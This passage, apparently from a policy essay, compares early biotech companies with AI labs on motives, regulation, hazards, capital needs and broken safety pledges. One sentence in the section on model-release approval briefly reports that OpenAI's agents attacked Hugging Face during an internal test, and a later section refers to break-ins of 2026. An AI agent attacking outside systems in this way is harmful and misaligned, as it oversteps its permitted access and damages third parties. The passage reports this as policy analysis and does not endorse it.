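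Companies also became less committed to NIH's voluntary system as other routes to market became clearer. By about 1985, several had bypassed its advisory committee and taken proposals directly to the agencies that would regulate their products. This suggests that they had valued the committee mainly as a way to get approval, although they still faced oversight from regulators with legal powers.

Biotech companies also spoke of a race. Richard Mahoney of Monsanto warned that America could lose its lead because of regulatory delays, and said he did not relish seeing farmers buy engineered seeds from Japan or Europe. People now make the same argument about AI, with China as the competitor. Both industries therefore faced competitive pressure, but a biotech company still had to wait for FDA approval before it could sell a drug.

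AI has no equivalent law, although the US government has occasionally acted as if there were one. The Future of Life Institute says the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended on national security grounds within days of its release in June 2026. NDTV describes the order as a ban on releasing Mythos to foreigners, which the government lifted on 30 June. In drug approval, a company knows beforehand what it has to prove, and neither account describes a process like that.

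*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would give the government power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. This requirement would still leave a gap similar to the one in biotech, because models can cause harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

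### The hazards of recombinant DNA shrank

The National Academies quote Alexander Rich of MIT, who estimated about ten years after Asilomar that scientists had done between 100,000 and a million recombinant DNA experiments without causing "a sniffle".

That is strong evidence about ordinary experiments. If 100,000 similar experiments produce no accident, and someone would have noticed one, the true accident rate is very probably below about 3 in 100,000. The evidence is much weaker for unusual organisms, or for releasing bacteria into fields, so the argument began again in the 1980s. In 1984 a federal judge blocked a field test of bacteria designed to reduce frost damage to plants, although NIH had approved the test.

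Genentech and Biogen may look better than they deserve because the hazard shrank. In the two-lab example, a lab multiplies its concern, w, by the harm it expects, so if that harm is close to zero, a company with a w of 10 has the same reason to go ahead as one with a w of 0. Nobody learned how either firm's founders would have behaved if insulin-producing bacteria had made people ill.

AI developers can't count on the same relief, because the break-ins of 2026 showed that at least some of the predicted hazards are real. Stelling and colleagues note that industries such as aviation learned from accidents, but that some AI accidents might be irreversible. The catastrophic risks may still prove exaggerated too, in which case the labs' broken pledges will have mattered less than they now seem to.

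### Capital on a different scale

Genentech raised $35 million when it sold shares to the public in 1980. Cetus raised $108 million the following year, which Harris describes as the largest such sale until then. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026, about 2,300 times as much as Genentech, and OpenAI's private funding round in March was about 3,500 times as large as Genentech's sale. American consumer prices have roughly quadrupled since 1980, so the ratios are closer to 600 and 900 after adjusting for inflation.

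The size of a share sale is an imperfect measure of how much money a company needs, because a company can raise more than it needs. But Genentech could pay for much of its early work with fees from Lilly, whereas Anthropic has enormous bills for computing power. A lab with such bills needs investors and customers who expect rapid growth. The need for capital therefore explains well why the AI labs' missions came under pressure, and why OpenAI gave investors better terms each time it changed its structure.

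The need for capital explains the pressure on companies better than it explains how they respond. Meta can pay for much of its AI work from advertising, yet it has lower grades than OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on outside investors. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms when it needed money. Needing capital makes it harder for a company to be cautious, but some have been cautious anyway.

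### What five companies can establish

The two biotech firms differ from the three AI labs in motive, regulation, hazard, capital and the decade they belong to, and universities led one field while companies led the other. Each of these differences separates the two groups perfectly, so the comparison can't show which one matters most.

Coincidence is also a problem. Five companies form ten possible pairs, so a trait that exactly two of them shared by chance would belong to Genentech and Biogen one time in ten. Someone who examined seven unrelated traits of this kind would have about a 52 percent chance of finding at least one that belonged to just those two companies.

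These five cases are also not independent. Daniel Adams invested in both Genentech and Biogen, OpenAI's founders were reacting to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. All five were also successful enough to attract attention. A lab whose founders cared so much about safety that they stayed small would not be on the list, because it would not be at the frontier. If competition eliminates the most cautious labs, studying only the survivors will understate the effect of competition.

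Five companies are more useful for testing sweeping claims, because one counterexample is enough to disprove them. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, which shows that competition does not make expensive restraint impossible. It also withdrew its pause pledge, so worried founders do not always keep their safety promises.

Comparing a company with itself at an earlier date is also better than comparing it with a drug firm in another decade. Largely the same people ran Anthropic in 2023, when it promised to pause, and in 2026, when it withdrew the promise. Their original motive can't explain the change. Stronger competition might, but so might ambiguous safety tests or the billions of dollars the founders had gained in the meantime.

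The most informative cases would be a frontier lab with worried founders that needs a regulator's approval to release a model, and a biotech firm founded for profit that has a dangerous product and no FDA to answer to. Nobody has observed either. If Congress passed a licensing law, researchers could compare the same labs before and after it took effect. They could also see whether Anthropic, Meta and xAI became more alike, as they should if rules matter more than founders.
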